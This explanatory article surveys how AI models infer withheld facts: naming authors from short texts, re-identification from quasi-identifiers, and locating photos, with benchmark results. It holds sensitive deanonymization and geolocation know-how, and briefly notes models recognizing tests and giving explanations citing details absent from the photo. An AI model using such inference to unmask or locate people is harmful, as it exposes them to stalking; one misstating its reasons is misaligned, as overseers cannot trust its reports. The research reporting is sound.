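# How AI systems infer information that people meant to withhold

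## What does it mean for an AI system to infer withheld information?

AI models can often work out facts that nobody gave them. A model may name the town where someone took a photograph, estimate a writer's age and job from a message about something else, link a pseudonymous account to a person, or recognize that a task is a test. In each case, someone left out a fact and the model inferred it from details included for other reasons. This ability matters for privacy. It also matters for AI safety, because developers sometimes rely on a model not having certain information, such as whether anyone is evaluating it.

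A simple example dates from April 2026, when the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted part of an unpublished column about watching another country's political television into Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 and asked it to guess the author. It named her. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (Piper, 2026) reports that the model also identified her from text she wrote in high school and from genres she had never published in. The samples included a student progress report, a film review and a college application essay, according to *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (SFist, 2026). ChatGPT named her only some of the time.

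Withheld information is a fact that a user, developer or evaluator has not told the model and believes the model does not have. Piper's name is one example. Withholding need not be deliberate, so the home city of someone who asks for a recipe without thinking about location also counts.

An AI system usually infers the withheld fact from an incidental cue, a detail that is present for some other reason, such as a spelling habit or a road marking, but carries information about something unstated. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi gave the model two short chat messages translated from Finnish, and it named Olli Järviniemi about half the time. The translation had removed most of the original wording, but few people in the world would write messages with the details that remained: one mentioned a list of about twenty Finns, both concerned experiments on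 language models, and the Finnish word "magia" (magic) had survived in one of them.

Metadata, or data about other data, can also reveal withheld information. Examples include a file's date, a folder's name and the coordinates that a phone writes into a photo file. A model that reads those coordinates learns where the photo was taken without inferring anything from the picture.

### Telling inference from its look-alikes

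A model can give a correct answer without inferring it, most simply when the text states the answer. *Truesight*, a LessWrong essay that proposes a benchmark for this ability, gives the example of a passage that begins "As a German engineer". The essay would also exclude cases where a company or place name gives the answer away, because the benchmark is meant to measure what style alone reveals. That definition is too narrow for someone worried about privacy, because a writer who mentions a local employer has still not told the model where they live.

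Software can also give the model a fact without the user noticing. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code puts clues such as the user's e-mail address into the prompt in its interactive mode, and *User awareness in frontier models* reproduced those clues to test the model under realistic conditions. To check for this possibility, Piper asked a friend to repeat her test on another computer, then ran it with no identifying context through the API, the interface that programmers use to send text to a model directly, and the answer stayed the same.

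Memorization means reproducing a fact seen in training rather than working it out from the input. Piper's drafts were unpublished, so the model is very unlikely to have memorized those passages with her name attached. But it must have learned from her published work to be able to name her. Naming an author therefore requires both memory and inference. The model draws on what it learned about Piper's style and subjects to infer that she wrote a new passage. Someone who has never published anything is much harder to name this way, though the model may still estimate their age or profession.

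Finally, web search can look like inference. A model with a search tool can look up a phrase, or collect clues and search for a person who fits them all. *Truesight* excludes search from its definition to measure what the model can do unaided. The person identified may not care about the difference, but it affects the remedy, because removing a web page doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

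Piper's checks rule out hidden account data, but they do not show whether the AI identified her by her style or her subject matter. She conceded that a political column narrows the list of likely authors when the writer has published so much. This applies less to the school report and the fiction.

Attribute inference means inferring a personal property, such as age, job or home city, without naming the person. Authorship attribution means deciding who wrote a text, with or without a list of candidates. Deanonymization means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record to a named person or to another account of the same person. The candidate pool is the set of people or accounts searched for a match, and its size strongly affects how hard the match is to find.

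### Why a few ordinary facts identify a person

The idea that harmless facts can together identify a person is much older than language models. In the 1990s, many US states released hospital records without names, but often with each patient's ZIP code (US postal code), birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It included the same three facts with each voter's name and address, so anyone who joined the two files could match names to diagnoses. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, Sweeney's earliest example was the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

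Such a join could probably single out most people in the United States. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used summary data from the 1990 census to estimate that ZIP code, sex and full birth date were probably unique for 87% of the US population, or 216 million people out of 248 million. The share was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county. Sweeney's term for such a combination is a quasi-identifier, meaning a set of facts that together point to one person or nearly one, although none of them is a name or an address. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle) repeated the estimate with the 2000 census and got 63%, so the 87% figure may be too high.

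Results of this size are unsurprising because a typical ZIP code has fewer residents than there are possible combinations of birth date and sex. In *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate*, Cook (2018) assumed lifetimes of 78 years, which gives 78 × 365 × 2 = 56,940 combinations, and an average ZIP code population of 9,330, or about six combinations per resident. If residents were spread across the combinations at random, each would have about an 85% chance of being the only person in their ZIP code with their combination.

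Bits give a common unit for facts of different kinds. One bit is the amount of information that cuts the number of possible people in half, and a fact that is true of a share *p* of them carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. Picking out one person among 8.2 billion takes about 33 bits, because 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion. Here is how far four unremarkable facts go, assuming that they are independent, so that none of them makes another more or less likely:

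| Fact | Share of people who fit | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in a certain city of one million | 1 in 8,200 | 13.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Holds a job that 1 person in 1,000 has | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 1,000 |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 500 |
| Day of birth, without the year | 1 in 365 | 8.5 | 1.4 |

The total is 32.5 bits, just short of what is needed to identify one person. Someone who fits the description should expect, on average, about 1.4 other people in the city to fit it too. Adding the year of birth would usually identify the person. With birth years spread over 78 years, the expected number of others falls to about 0.02.

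When the facts are dependent, they add up to fewer bits if they usually go together, because they are partly redundant, and to more bits if the combination is unusual. In general, p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A), and p(B given A) may be far from B's share of the whole population. Suppose that nine in ten people who hold the job in the table are women. Learning that the person is a woman then adds only 0.15 bits and leaves 900 people, where the table has 500. Learning the day of birth as well leaves about 2.5. Learning that the person is a man adds 3.3 bits and leaves 100 people, and the day of birth then lowers the expected number to 0.3.

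Sweeney found the same effect in real places. The ZIP code 60602 in Chicago consisted mainly of a retirement community, and fewer than twelve people under 65 lived there. Being under 65 is common nationally, but in that ZIP code it nearly identifies a person, so nobody can judge how revealing a combination is from the frequency of each fact alone. Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, added up 29.7 bits for ZIP code, sex and birth date, assuming they are independent. That would be enough to single out every American, yet the census estimates of the share who can be singled out are 87% and 63%. The average number of bits doesn't reflect the situation of people who live in crowded ZIP codes among many others their own age.

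Sweeney's method needed particular fields that appeared in both files, but a later attack could use almost any facts. In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a subscriber's record could be found from a few things an attacker might know about that person's viewing. Netflix had told the public that even customers who knew all their own ratings probably could not find themselves reliably in the data. The paper's algorithm scores every record by how well its ratings and dates agree with what the attacker knows, and gives more weight to films that few people rated. It declares a match only if the gap between the best score and the runner-up is large relative to the general spread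 of scores.

Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even when two of the eight were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, an attacker with two dated ratings needed only about 3 more bits of information to identify the record, compared with about 19 for an attacker who knew nothing about the subscriber. Narayanan and Shmatikov also matched records to known users of the Internet Movie Database, a public review site, and so uncovered their apparent political preferences.

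No publisher could have prevented this by deleting the sensitive columns, because any film could serve as the clue. This is even more true of ordinary writing, where any detail could be a clue. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), who use language models to match accounts in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, point out that writing was still fairly safe for years because such attacks needed data already in table form.

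### Why training to predict text teaches inference about writers

A language model can learn to identify people without being trained specifically to do so. In its basic training, it predicts the next token of a text (a token may be a word or only part of one), and each correction makes the token that actually came next a little more probable. What comes next depends heavily on who is writing. A tenure-track economist and a high school student, two of the examples in *Truesight*, will continue the same half-sentence differently. A model therefore predicts better if it picks up signs of who the writer is, and training reinforces whatever improves prediction.

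Probability theory puts this in one line:

p(next word | text) = Σ over authors of p(next word | text, author) × p(author | text)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is what the model is trained to estimate, the probability of each possible next word given the text so far. On the right, the first factor is how likely a particular author would be to write that word at this point. The second is how likely it is, given the text so far, that this author is writing it. The sum runs over everyone who might have written the text. "Author" can also stand for a type of writer, such as a nurse from Manila, so the same process yields attributes as well as names. The equation describes an ideal predictor. A real model only approximates it and need not contain anything like a list of authors.

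A small example shows how the second factor moves. Suppose only two people, Ann and Ben, could have written a text, and they are equally likely. Ann uses "whilst" once in 1,000 words and Ben once in 20,000. The next word turns out to be "whilst". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

p(Ann | "whilst") = (0.5 × 1/1,000) / (0.5 × 1/1,000 + 0.5 × 1/20,000) = 20/21 ≈ 95%

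A better guess about who wrote the text also helps the model predict later words. Suppose Ann writes "colour" 98% of the time and "color" otherwise, while Ben does the reverse. Before "whilst" appeared, the best forecast for the British spelling was 50%. Afterwards it is 0.952 × 0.98 + 0.048 × 0.02, or about 93%.

One distinctive word is weak evidence when there are many possible writers. If Ann were one of a million equally likely writers and all the others wrote like Ben, a single "whilst" would still leave it very unlikely that she wrote the text. Five independent words, each as strong a clue as "whilst", would put the odds at about 3 to 1 that she did. A paragraph can easily contain five clues if we also count topic, punctuation and opinions.

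The pseudonymous researcher janus measured an update of this kind on the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4, the model before it was trained to be a chat assistant. Janus gave the model a forum comment followed by the words "comment by" and read off the probabilities it assigned to possible names. For a comment by the essayist Gwern Branwen, "gwern" got about 92%. For a comment by the AI researcher Beth Barnes, the right name got only about 6%, but that was about 1,098 times the probability the model gave Barnes's name after Gwern's comment. This amounts to about 10 bits of evidence from one comment. Gwern's more than 11,000 earlier comments on the forum help explain the gap between 92% and 6%, since they made that name a likely guess before the model read the comment. Two comments prove little about accuracy in general, but they show that a model can extract a good deal of evidence about an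 author and still fail to name the person.

### The word "truesight"

Truesight is an informal name for a model's ability to infer facts about a text's author from the text alone. An early written use is in *Impressions from base GPT-4*, a LessWrong discussion where janus defined it as the "ability to infer things about the user / latent variables behind the prompt". A latent variable here is something that shaped a text without appearing in it, such as the writer's age or reason for writing. The term seems to be borrowed from the game Dungeons & Dragons, though janus did not explain the choice in that discussion. In the game, according to the Forgotten Realms Wiki, a creature with truesight can see in magical darkness, notice invisible things and see through illusions.

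The notes in that discussion also record how truesight failed. GPT-4's base model tended to judge janus very well from more than a couple of paragraphs of careful writing. With less text, it assumed someone closer to a stereotype, who was demographically more typical for the work, more conventionally educated, and interested in the technology for more usual reasons. This fits the equation above, because p(author | text) stays close to what is common among writers of that kind when there is little evidence.

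In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, Gwern suggests a way to measure how much inferring a text's author helps a model predict the text. (SAEs, or sparse autoencoders, break a model's internal activity into simpler features.) An experimenter would force the model to treat one person's text as another's and record how much worse its predictions became, in bits per character. This method has the advantage of not relying on the model's answers. Asking a model who wrote something gives only a lower bound on what it can infer, since it may be unable to put the inference into words or may have learned in training that such guesses are rude. Methods for bringing out an ability that a model does not display when asked plainly are called elicitation.

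### Precision and recall

Judging how well a model identifies people requires counting its failures as well as its successes, and two measures do this. Precision is the share of the model's guesses that are correct. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom it identifies correctly. Suppose a model reads passages by 40 people, all of whom it could in principle name. It guesses for ten of them, gets eight right, and declines to answer for the other 30. Its precision is 8/10, or 80%, and its recall is 8/40, or 20%. If the experimenter makes it guess every time and it gets 14 right, recall rises to 35% and precision falls to 35%. A claim that a model "identifies people with 80% accuracy" could therefore mean very different things depending on how often the model was allowed to decline.

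A later study by Sweeney's team examined the profiles of 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, which publishes people's DNA data. About 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that the team put names to 241 of them by comparing these details with voter rolls and other public records, and that the project confirmed 97% of the names were right if nicknames counted. Precision was thus 97%, and recall among the 579 was about 40%. A combination of facts can be unique in the whole country and still not reveal who someone is if no available list connects it to a name.

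Precision also depends on what share of the accounts have a true counterpart in the candidate pool, as Lermen and colleagues stress. Suppose an attacker correctly matches half of the accounts that have a counterpart and wrongly matches 1% of those that don't. If 500 of 1,000 accounts have a counterpart, the attacker makes 250 correct matches and 5 false ones, a precision of 98%. If only 10 of the 1,000 have one, the attacker makes 5 correct matches and about 10 false ones, so about two-thirds of the matches identify the wrong person.

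## How well can models tell where a photo was taken?

The best AI models of 2026 usually place an outdoor photo in the right region, and roughly one time in four or five they come within a kilometer of where it was taken. They can do this from the picture alone, without metadata. Researchers call the task geolocation. Many of their tests borrow from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a Google Street View scene and mark its location on a map.

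### From image to coordinates

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It converts the picture into numbers, processes them together with the question, and predicts the answer piece by piece. It produces coordinates the same way, without a special procedure for maps. Its training included many pictures and descriptions of places, so a style of road sign makes some countries more probable than others.

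In an example from Georgia Tech, Radu Casapu, the 2025 GeoGuessr world champion, narrowed down the location of a rural scene with a white-walled house in the distance. The house's red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which pointed to northern Portugal or the neighboring Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, as they often are in Spain but not in Portugal, which left Galicia.

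In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked models to write out their reasoning, then sorted the details the models mentioned into twelve categories. OpenAI's GPT-4o most often cited roads, the layout of streets and buildings, architecture and vegetation. It rarely cited famous landmarks or the light and shadow that can reveal the hemisphere or season. Signs and written language especially helped both models and people.

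A reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps, can also re-examine the photo before it answers. OpenAI's o3 can crop and enlarge part of a photo to read a distant sign, then check whether the new detail fits the places it is considering. With web access, it can look up the name on the sign.

Narrowing a photo's location from a region to an exact spot takes more information than finding the region. A circle with a radius of 200 km covers about 1/1,200 of the Earth's land, so locating a random point on land to within 200 km takes about 10 bits. Locating it to within 1 km takes about 25.5 bits. A shop name or an unusual building can supply the extra information, but trees and lane markings can't, because they look the same for many kilometers.

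Specialized systems could locate photos before general models could. In 2008 James Hays and Alexei Efros published IM2GPS, which searched 6 million geotagged pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr for the closest matches to a photo, according to slides from Georgia Tech. Later systems divided the world into cells and learned to pick the one where a photo was taken. PIGEON, developed at Stanford University, combined these approaches. It chose a cell, then compared the photo with learned examples to refine its guess within that cell. Its developers did not release the trained model, citing the ethical risks of public use.

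### How researchers score a guess

The basic measure is distance error, the shortest distance over the Earth's surface between the guess and the true location. Researchers usually report the median, since a few guesses on the wrong continent can dominate the mean. They also report the share of guesses that fall within fixed distances of the true location, commonly 1 km for a street, 25 km for a city and 200 km for a region.

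GeoGuessr's own score runs from 0 to 5,000. The company doesn't publish the rule, but researchers have worked out a close approximation for the world map, where *d* is the distance error in kilometers:

score = 5000 × e^(−*d*/1492.7)

A guess 200 km away scores about 4,373 (200/1492.7 is about 0.134, and e^(−0.134) is about 0.875). A guess 2,000 km away scores about 1,309.

This rule suits a game but is a poor guide to privacy. A guess 5 km from someone's house scores 4,983, and a guess 500 m away scores 4,998. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026), a test by the investigative outlet Bellingcat, therefore added a logarithmic score that gives the same credit for every tenfold reduction in error, whether from 500 km to 50 km or from 5 km to 500 m.

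### What the tests of 2025 found

Jay and colleagues collected 1,602 Street View images taken near 1,563 cities in 88 countries and gave each model one image at a time. OpenAI's o1 did best, naming the right country for 85% of the images and the right city for 14%, with a median error of 183 km and a mean of 681 km. Eight volunteers, including the researchers, had a median error of 3,737 km. They had little or no experience of location-guessing games.

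Extra views helped the larger models. Jay and colleagues let models turn the camera and guess again, and by the fifth guess the mean error had fallen by 28% for GPT-4o and by 31% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Someone who posts several pictures from the same place gives a model a similar advantage.

Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of photo. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four datasets after removing all metadata. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, placed 61% of photos that resembled social media posts within 1 km of their true location, compared with 23% and 19% of photos in two Flickr datasets. On 500 street-level images from around the world, it came within 100 km only 11.6% of the time.

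About 85% of the photos in the social media set contained text, so the 61% mostly describes photos with text. The street-level result is harder to explain. It looks much worse than o1's median of 183 km, but the models and prompts differed. Jay and colleagues also sampled only around cities of at least 50,000 people, whereas the street-level set included rural areas.

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested o3 on 50 photos of someone standing in front of a private home in the United States, which is closer to the case that worries people most. o3's guess was within one mile of the true location for 60% of the photos and within five miles for 84%. The front yard and the street layout were among the cues it used most.

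A real attack would probably be less accurate than these numbers suggest. Luo and colleagues tried several prompts on each image and counted the most accurate answer, but a stalker who doesn't know the address can't tell which answer that is. The images also came from Google Maps, not from people's own accounts. With only 50 images, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%.

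*Mission: Impossible* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, compared older systems, general models and purpose-built tools on the same scale. The researchers assembled 50,000 photos from around the world, excluding indoor scenes. They also built a system, Ethan, by further training a vision-language model on 30,000 of the photos and prompting it to go through the cues in order, from road markings and soil to vehicles and buildings.

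| System | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreetCLIP (older academic system) | 10.2% | 28.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 20.7% | 42.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 23.2% | 46.0% | 70.1% |
| GeoSpy (commercial tool) | 25.0% | 53.2% | 74.0% |
| Ethan | 28.7% | 59.2% | 91.4% |

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step added only two to four percentage points, so anyone could get most of its ability with a simple request. Ethan's figures need some caution because they are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues report that 95.6% of its guesses fell within 750 km and 99.3% within 2,500 km, with an average error of 499 km. But even if every guess lay at the far edge of its distance band, and the remaining 0.7% were on the opposite side of the planet, the average would be only about 336 km. Either one of the figures is wrong or they come from different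 sets of photos.

### Where performance stands in 2026

Model rankings have changed every few months. In June 2025 Bellingcat ran 500 tests, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high won clearly, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. Google's AI Mode led the next round in August. By October 2026, Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon were at the top.

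Anthropic, an AI developer, ran the largest of the new tests. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) used 6,000 geotagged photos from Flickr, balanced by continent and filtered to remove pictures that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups. The models had no access to search, tools or metadata.

| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
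|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights, from Moonshot AI) | 385 km | 16.7% |

Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 finds the exact spot far more often. That difference matters most to someone whose home is in the picture, and a ranking by median distance would not show it. Kimi K3's weights are also public, so people can run it on their own computers, where a company can't enforce its usage rules.

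Anthropic concluded that its best models were approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photos. It had no human results on the same pictures, so it compared the models with players in GeoGuessr duels that PIGEON's developers had analyzed. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km, and the next division down had 174 km. The players could pan and move around Street View scenes, while the models saw a single frame. Street View scenes may also be harder or easier to place than the Flickr photos the models were given.

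Models did less well on real championship rounds. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in an offline copy of Street View where they could turn, zoom and move around. On 42 rounds from the 2023 and 2024 world finals, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, which corresponds to an error of 207 km. The human finalists averaged 4,770 points, or 70 km.

The human figure is somewhat generous because it takes the better of two finalists' guesses in each round. But the finalists had one minute per round, while the models had up to 40 steps, though no map to point at. The two 2026 results are compatible because Mao and colleagues did not test the Mythos models, and world finalists are better than the average top-division player. The best models now seem to beat almost everyone at this task. Whether they beat the very best people is unsettled, because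 nobody has yet given both the same ordinary photos under the same conditions.

Across all 23 models in that benchmark, 46% of attempts on the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or declined to guess. On another set of 80 places, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points overall but 4,324 on the places it answered, so it must have answered only about 23 of them. A model with a low average can therefore still be accurate when it answers, and a different prompt might be enough to make it guess.

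### Have the models seen these places before?

Street View images may be in the training data, so a model could be recalling a picture it has seen. Jay and colleagues considered this very unlikely for any particular view, because they pointed the camera in a random direction at a random spot among billions of stitched images. But the model could still have seen the same street from a few meters away.

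Models could also learn clues specific to Street View, as expert players do. In *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), experts explained their guesses partly by the camera quality, the visible parts of the camera car and which roads Google has covered. None of these clues would help with a photo from someone's phone, so Street View scores may overstate the privacy risk of ordinary photos.

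Other kinds of photo give a better check. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* page describes a benchmark with five maps, one of which consists of user-uploaded photos. Most models were tested on about 100 images per map, but some expensive ones were tested on as few as 20. With 20 images, one wrong country changes the share of correct countries by five percentage points. Anthropic repeated its Flickr test on photos from after the models' training cutoff and got a similar spread of results.

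Postma and Ramalho ran the strongest check for memorization, using 52 photos that had never been online. Many were deliberately difficult, and each model had to give one set of coordinates per photo. Several models placed at least 10 photos within a kilometer of the true location, and the best placed more than half within 25 km. They couldn't have done this by remembering those particular images. Mao and colleagues likewise found no sign that the broadcast championship rounds gave models an advantage, since 19 of the 23 models scored higher on places the researchers had picked themselves.

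To locate a photo, the model still draws on memory, as Claude did when it named Kelsey Piper. It can have learned what the street in the background looks like from other pictures and descriptions, even if the person kept this photo private until uploading it.

### Missing and false metadata

Cameras and phones usually write EXIF (Exchangeable Image File Format) data into a photo file, including the date and often the GPS coordinates. Liu and colleagues point out that Facebook and Instagram remove this data from the pictures they display but keep it in their own databases. Removing it is worthwhile, but Grainge and colleagues and Anthropic both withheld the metadata from the models, and their results show how much models can still infer from the picture alone.

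False metadata is also an unreliable defense. In 2025 Sam Patterson, a master-level GeoGuessr player, competed against o3 and put false coordinates in the images' EXIF data, but the model still beat him. A match against one player is weak evidence about average accuracy, but it shows that a model can disregard coordinates that conflict with the scene. A false location might work better on a photo of a plain wall or a forest, where nothing visible contradicts it.

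Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) also shows that current models can infer location from images. The risks listed by the campaign group include identification, tracking, data leakage, commercial misuse and threats aimed particularly at women. Several of these don't require a street address. An abusive former partner may only need to know which town someone has moved to, so an estimate that is off by 20 km can still be harmful.

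### Where models fail

Models make some of their largest errors on scenes without distinctive objects. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o placed a photo of a Brazilian rainforest in the Philippines, and LLaVA, an open model, placed one of a Qatari desert in Egypt. Rainforest and desert are evidence of climate, but too many places share them to identify the location. Street View has few images of China, Russia and much of Africa, so benchmarks built on it provide little evidence of accuracy there.

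A strong clue can also mislead a model. Anthropic's test included a pub called the Stag's Head in Cape Town. Mythos 5 combined the name with other details and got the city right. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 first matched the name to a better-known pub in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, while Opus 5 rejected that match because the other details didn't fit and answered Melbourne, Australia.

In Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, once a model had the location wrong, it often got the date and photographer wrong as well. In one case, xAI's Grok mistook a picture of flooding in Spain for Venice because other clues suggested a European country.

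Web access doesn't always make a photo easier to place. Jay and colleagues gave GPT-4o the top ten results of a Google Lens reverse image search and let it revise its guess. The share of photos it placed in the correct country fell from 80% to 4%, probably because most of the results were irrelevant and the model relied on them anyway. Newer models may handle search results better.

Models are separately weak at exploring. Mao and colleagues also asked them to find, read or count objects that were out of sight at the start, and the best model got 35% right. In the four models whose failures they examined, the most common cause was poor reasoning about where to go rather than failing to recognize what was in view. This matters less for privacy than for robots, since a person's photo normally shows a fixed view. Some tools also refuse to locate certain pictures, as the commercial service GeoSeer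 did with four of Bellingcat's 52.

### Do the stated reasons match the cues?

A model that names the right place can still give bad reasons for it. Talreja and colleagues collected 800 explanations of 500 scenes from three top GeoGuessr players, including Casapu. A language model compared each vision-language model's explanation with an expert's, point by point. The resulting F1 score, out of 100, combines precision (how well the model's points agree with the expert's) with recall (how well they cover the expert's).

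The best models were nearly as good as the experts at naming the country. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 91% of scenes, while the three experts were right for 90% to 97%. The gap was larger for explanations. The experts' explanations scored about 57 when compared with one another, and those of the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. As a baseline, the researchers told a language model the location but showed it no picture, and the reasons it made up scored 18. Some small open models scored only slightly higher.

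Models that gave better explanations did not guess locations more accurately. GPT-4.1 gave the best explanations of any model but named the right country only 78% of the time.

Two experts often notice different things in the same scene, so a model's stated reason can differ from an expert's and still be true. Invented details are stronger evidence that a stated reason is false. Talreja and colleagues found that models often named the place first and then listed supporting evidence, some of which was not in the photo. A bollard that isn't in the photo can't have led the model to guess Austria, so the explanation either leaves out what did or mixes it with details that played no part.

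Covering part of a photo shows more directly what a model relies on. Luo and colleagues gave o3 a photo of a church in Suzhou, China, and it identified the building. When they hid the steel cross, o3 could name only the city, apparently from the broad water and the skyline. In other photos, hiding one cue made little difference because several remained. Someone who blurs only the details in a model's explanation may therefore miss others that it relies on.

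## Can a model name an author from a short passage?

A model can often name the author if the writer has published a lot. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 more than 15,000 confidential peer reviews, one at a time. It named the reviewer for 55% of them, without web access or a list of candidates. The success rate is close to zero for people whose writing the models have had little exposure to.

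### Counting small words

Authorship attribution is much older than language models. Its best-known case is the Federalist Papers, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 under the shared pseudonym Publius. Hamilton and Madison were each later credited with the same twelve essays. In a 1964 book, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace attributed all twelve to Madison, mainly by counting function words such as "upon", "by" and "to", whose frequency depends little on the subject.

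Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words and Madison about once in 5,000. Suppose a disputed essay of 2,000 words doesn't contain the word. If each use were independent, the chance of its absence would be e^(−6), or 0.25%, for Hamilton and e^(−0.4), or 67%, for Madison. The absence would then favor Madison by about 270 to 1. Writers tend to repeat a word they have just used, so Mosteller and Wallace used a distribution that allows for this clustering and gives less extreme odds. They then combined the evidence from about thirty words.

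This method needs long texts. In a 125-word passage, the length of Kelsey Piper's column fragment, the absence of "upon" would favor Madison by only 1.4 to 1. Anyone who names an author from so little text must use many more cues than a short list of common words.

Topic is another obvious clue to authorship, but researchers usually try to exclude it. If one candidate writes about banking and another about the army, a program can tell them apart by the word "bank" and then fail on a letter about the weather. Topic is therefore a confound, because it varies with the author and can produce correct answers for the wrong reason. In 2018, PAN, a series of competitions in text forensics, set a task using fan fiction. The disputed stories were all set in one fictional world and the candidates' known stories in others. According to Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *LLM One-Shot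 Style Transfer for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, neural networks trained for attribution often struggle when topic is no longer a clue.

### Naming someone without a list of candidates

Mosteller and Wallace had two candidates and plenty of known writing by each. A language model asked only "who wrote this?" is given no list of candidates or writing samples, so it relies on what it learned in training. Each cue in the passage shifts the probabilities of names, as in the earlier example of Ann and Ben. The candidates are, in effect, everyone whose writing appeared often enough in the training data with a name attached.

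The model also has to turn what it has learned into an answer, and training it as a chat assistant can interfere with this. Janus's test on forum comments, described earlier, used the base version of GPT-4. A weaker base model with the same training cutoff, davinci-002, gave Gwern's name a probability 66 times lower and Beth Barnes's name one 576 times lower, so the ability depended heavily on how strong the model was. But in the discussion around janus's test, the chat version of GPT-4 attributed Barnes's comment to famous people in the field, such as Sam Altman and Yann LeCun. Participants called this mode collapse, meaning that the model's answers had narrowed to a small set.

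### Writers test their own unpublished text

Piper had used her unpublished writing as a private test of new models for some time. She usually gave them 1,000 words, and most answers were wrong but flattering, according to a post that SFist quotes. Claude Opus 4.7 was the first model to pass. These are the answers that Piper reported:

| Text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
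| Political column, 125 words | Kelsey Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Kelsey Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Kelsey Piper | Kelsey Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Kelsey Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay | Kelsey Piper | Kelsey Piper | not reported |

The columnist Megan McArdle then looked for the shortest passage from which a model could identify her as the author. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes her results. Opus 4.7 needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she had begun almost 20 years earlier and 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel. For a eulogy for her mother, 124 words were enough. She had removed some of the most specific biographical details from the eulogy, but those that remained may have helped.

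Less famous writers got similar results. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) describes having a very minor internet presence, yet Opus 4.7 reliably identified Stevens from new text. Stevens first cleared the account's custom instructions and changed its user name to "Unknown Visitor". Such precautions matter because account settings can influence the answer. One reader who repeated Piper's test kept getting other names, most of which were on a list of favorite writers in the reader's own settings. After the reader deleted the list, Opus 4.7 named Piper every time.

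Other attempts failed. One forum user tried eight pieces and got four correct answers, which seemed to depend on subjects publicly associated with the user. Users also reported that the next version, Opus 4.8, more often declined to guess and was less accurate when it did.

Most of these people asked once or a few times, but a model can give different answers to the same question. Järviniemi ran the two translated chat messages 30 times. Opus 4.7 answered "Olli Järviniemi" 12 times and "Oliver Järviniemi" once. The other 17 times it named Kaj Sotala, another Finn who writes on the forum LessWrong, so a single run would probably have given the wrong name. On a 300-word mathematical proof in Finnish, Opus 4.7 was right five times out of six, and the older Opus 4.6 was right once.

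None of this gives a success rate for writers in general. People are more likely to publish a test that startled them than one in which the model failed to name the author, and most of the testers were bloggers or journalists with years of work online.

### Fifteen thousand confidential reviews

Desai and colleagues avoided that selection by using almost a whole archive. Their main collection holds 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so no model could have memorized who wrote them. One team member, who had co-chaired the conference program, ran all the experiments on these reviews so that nobody else saw them.

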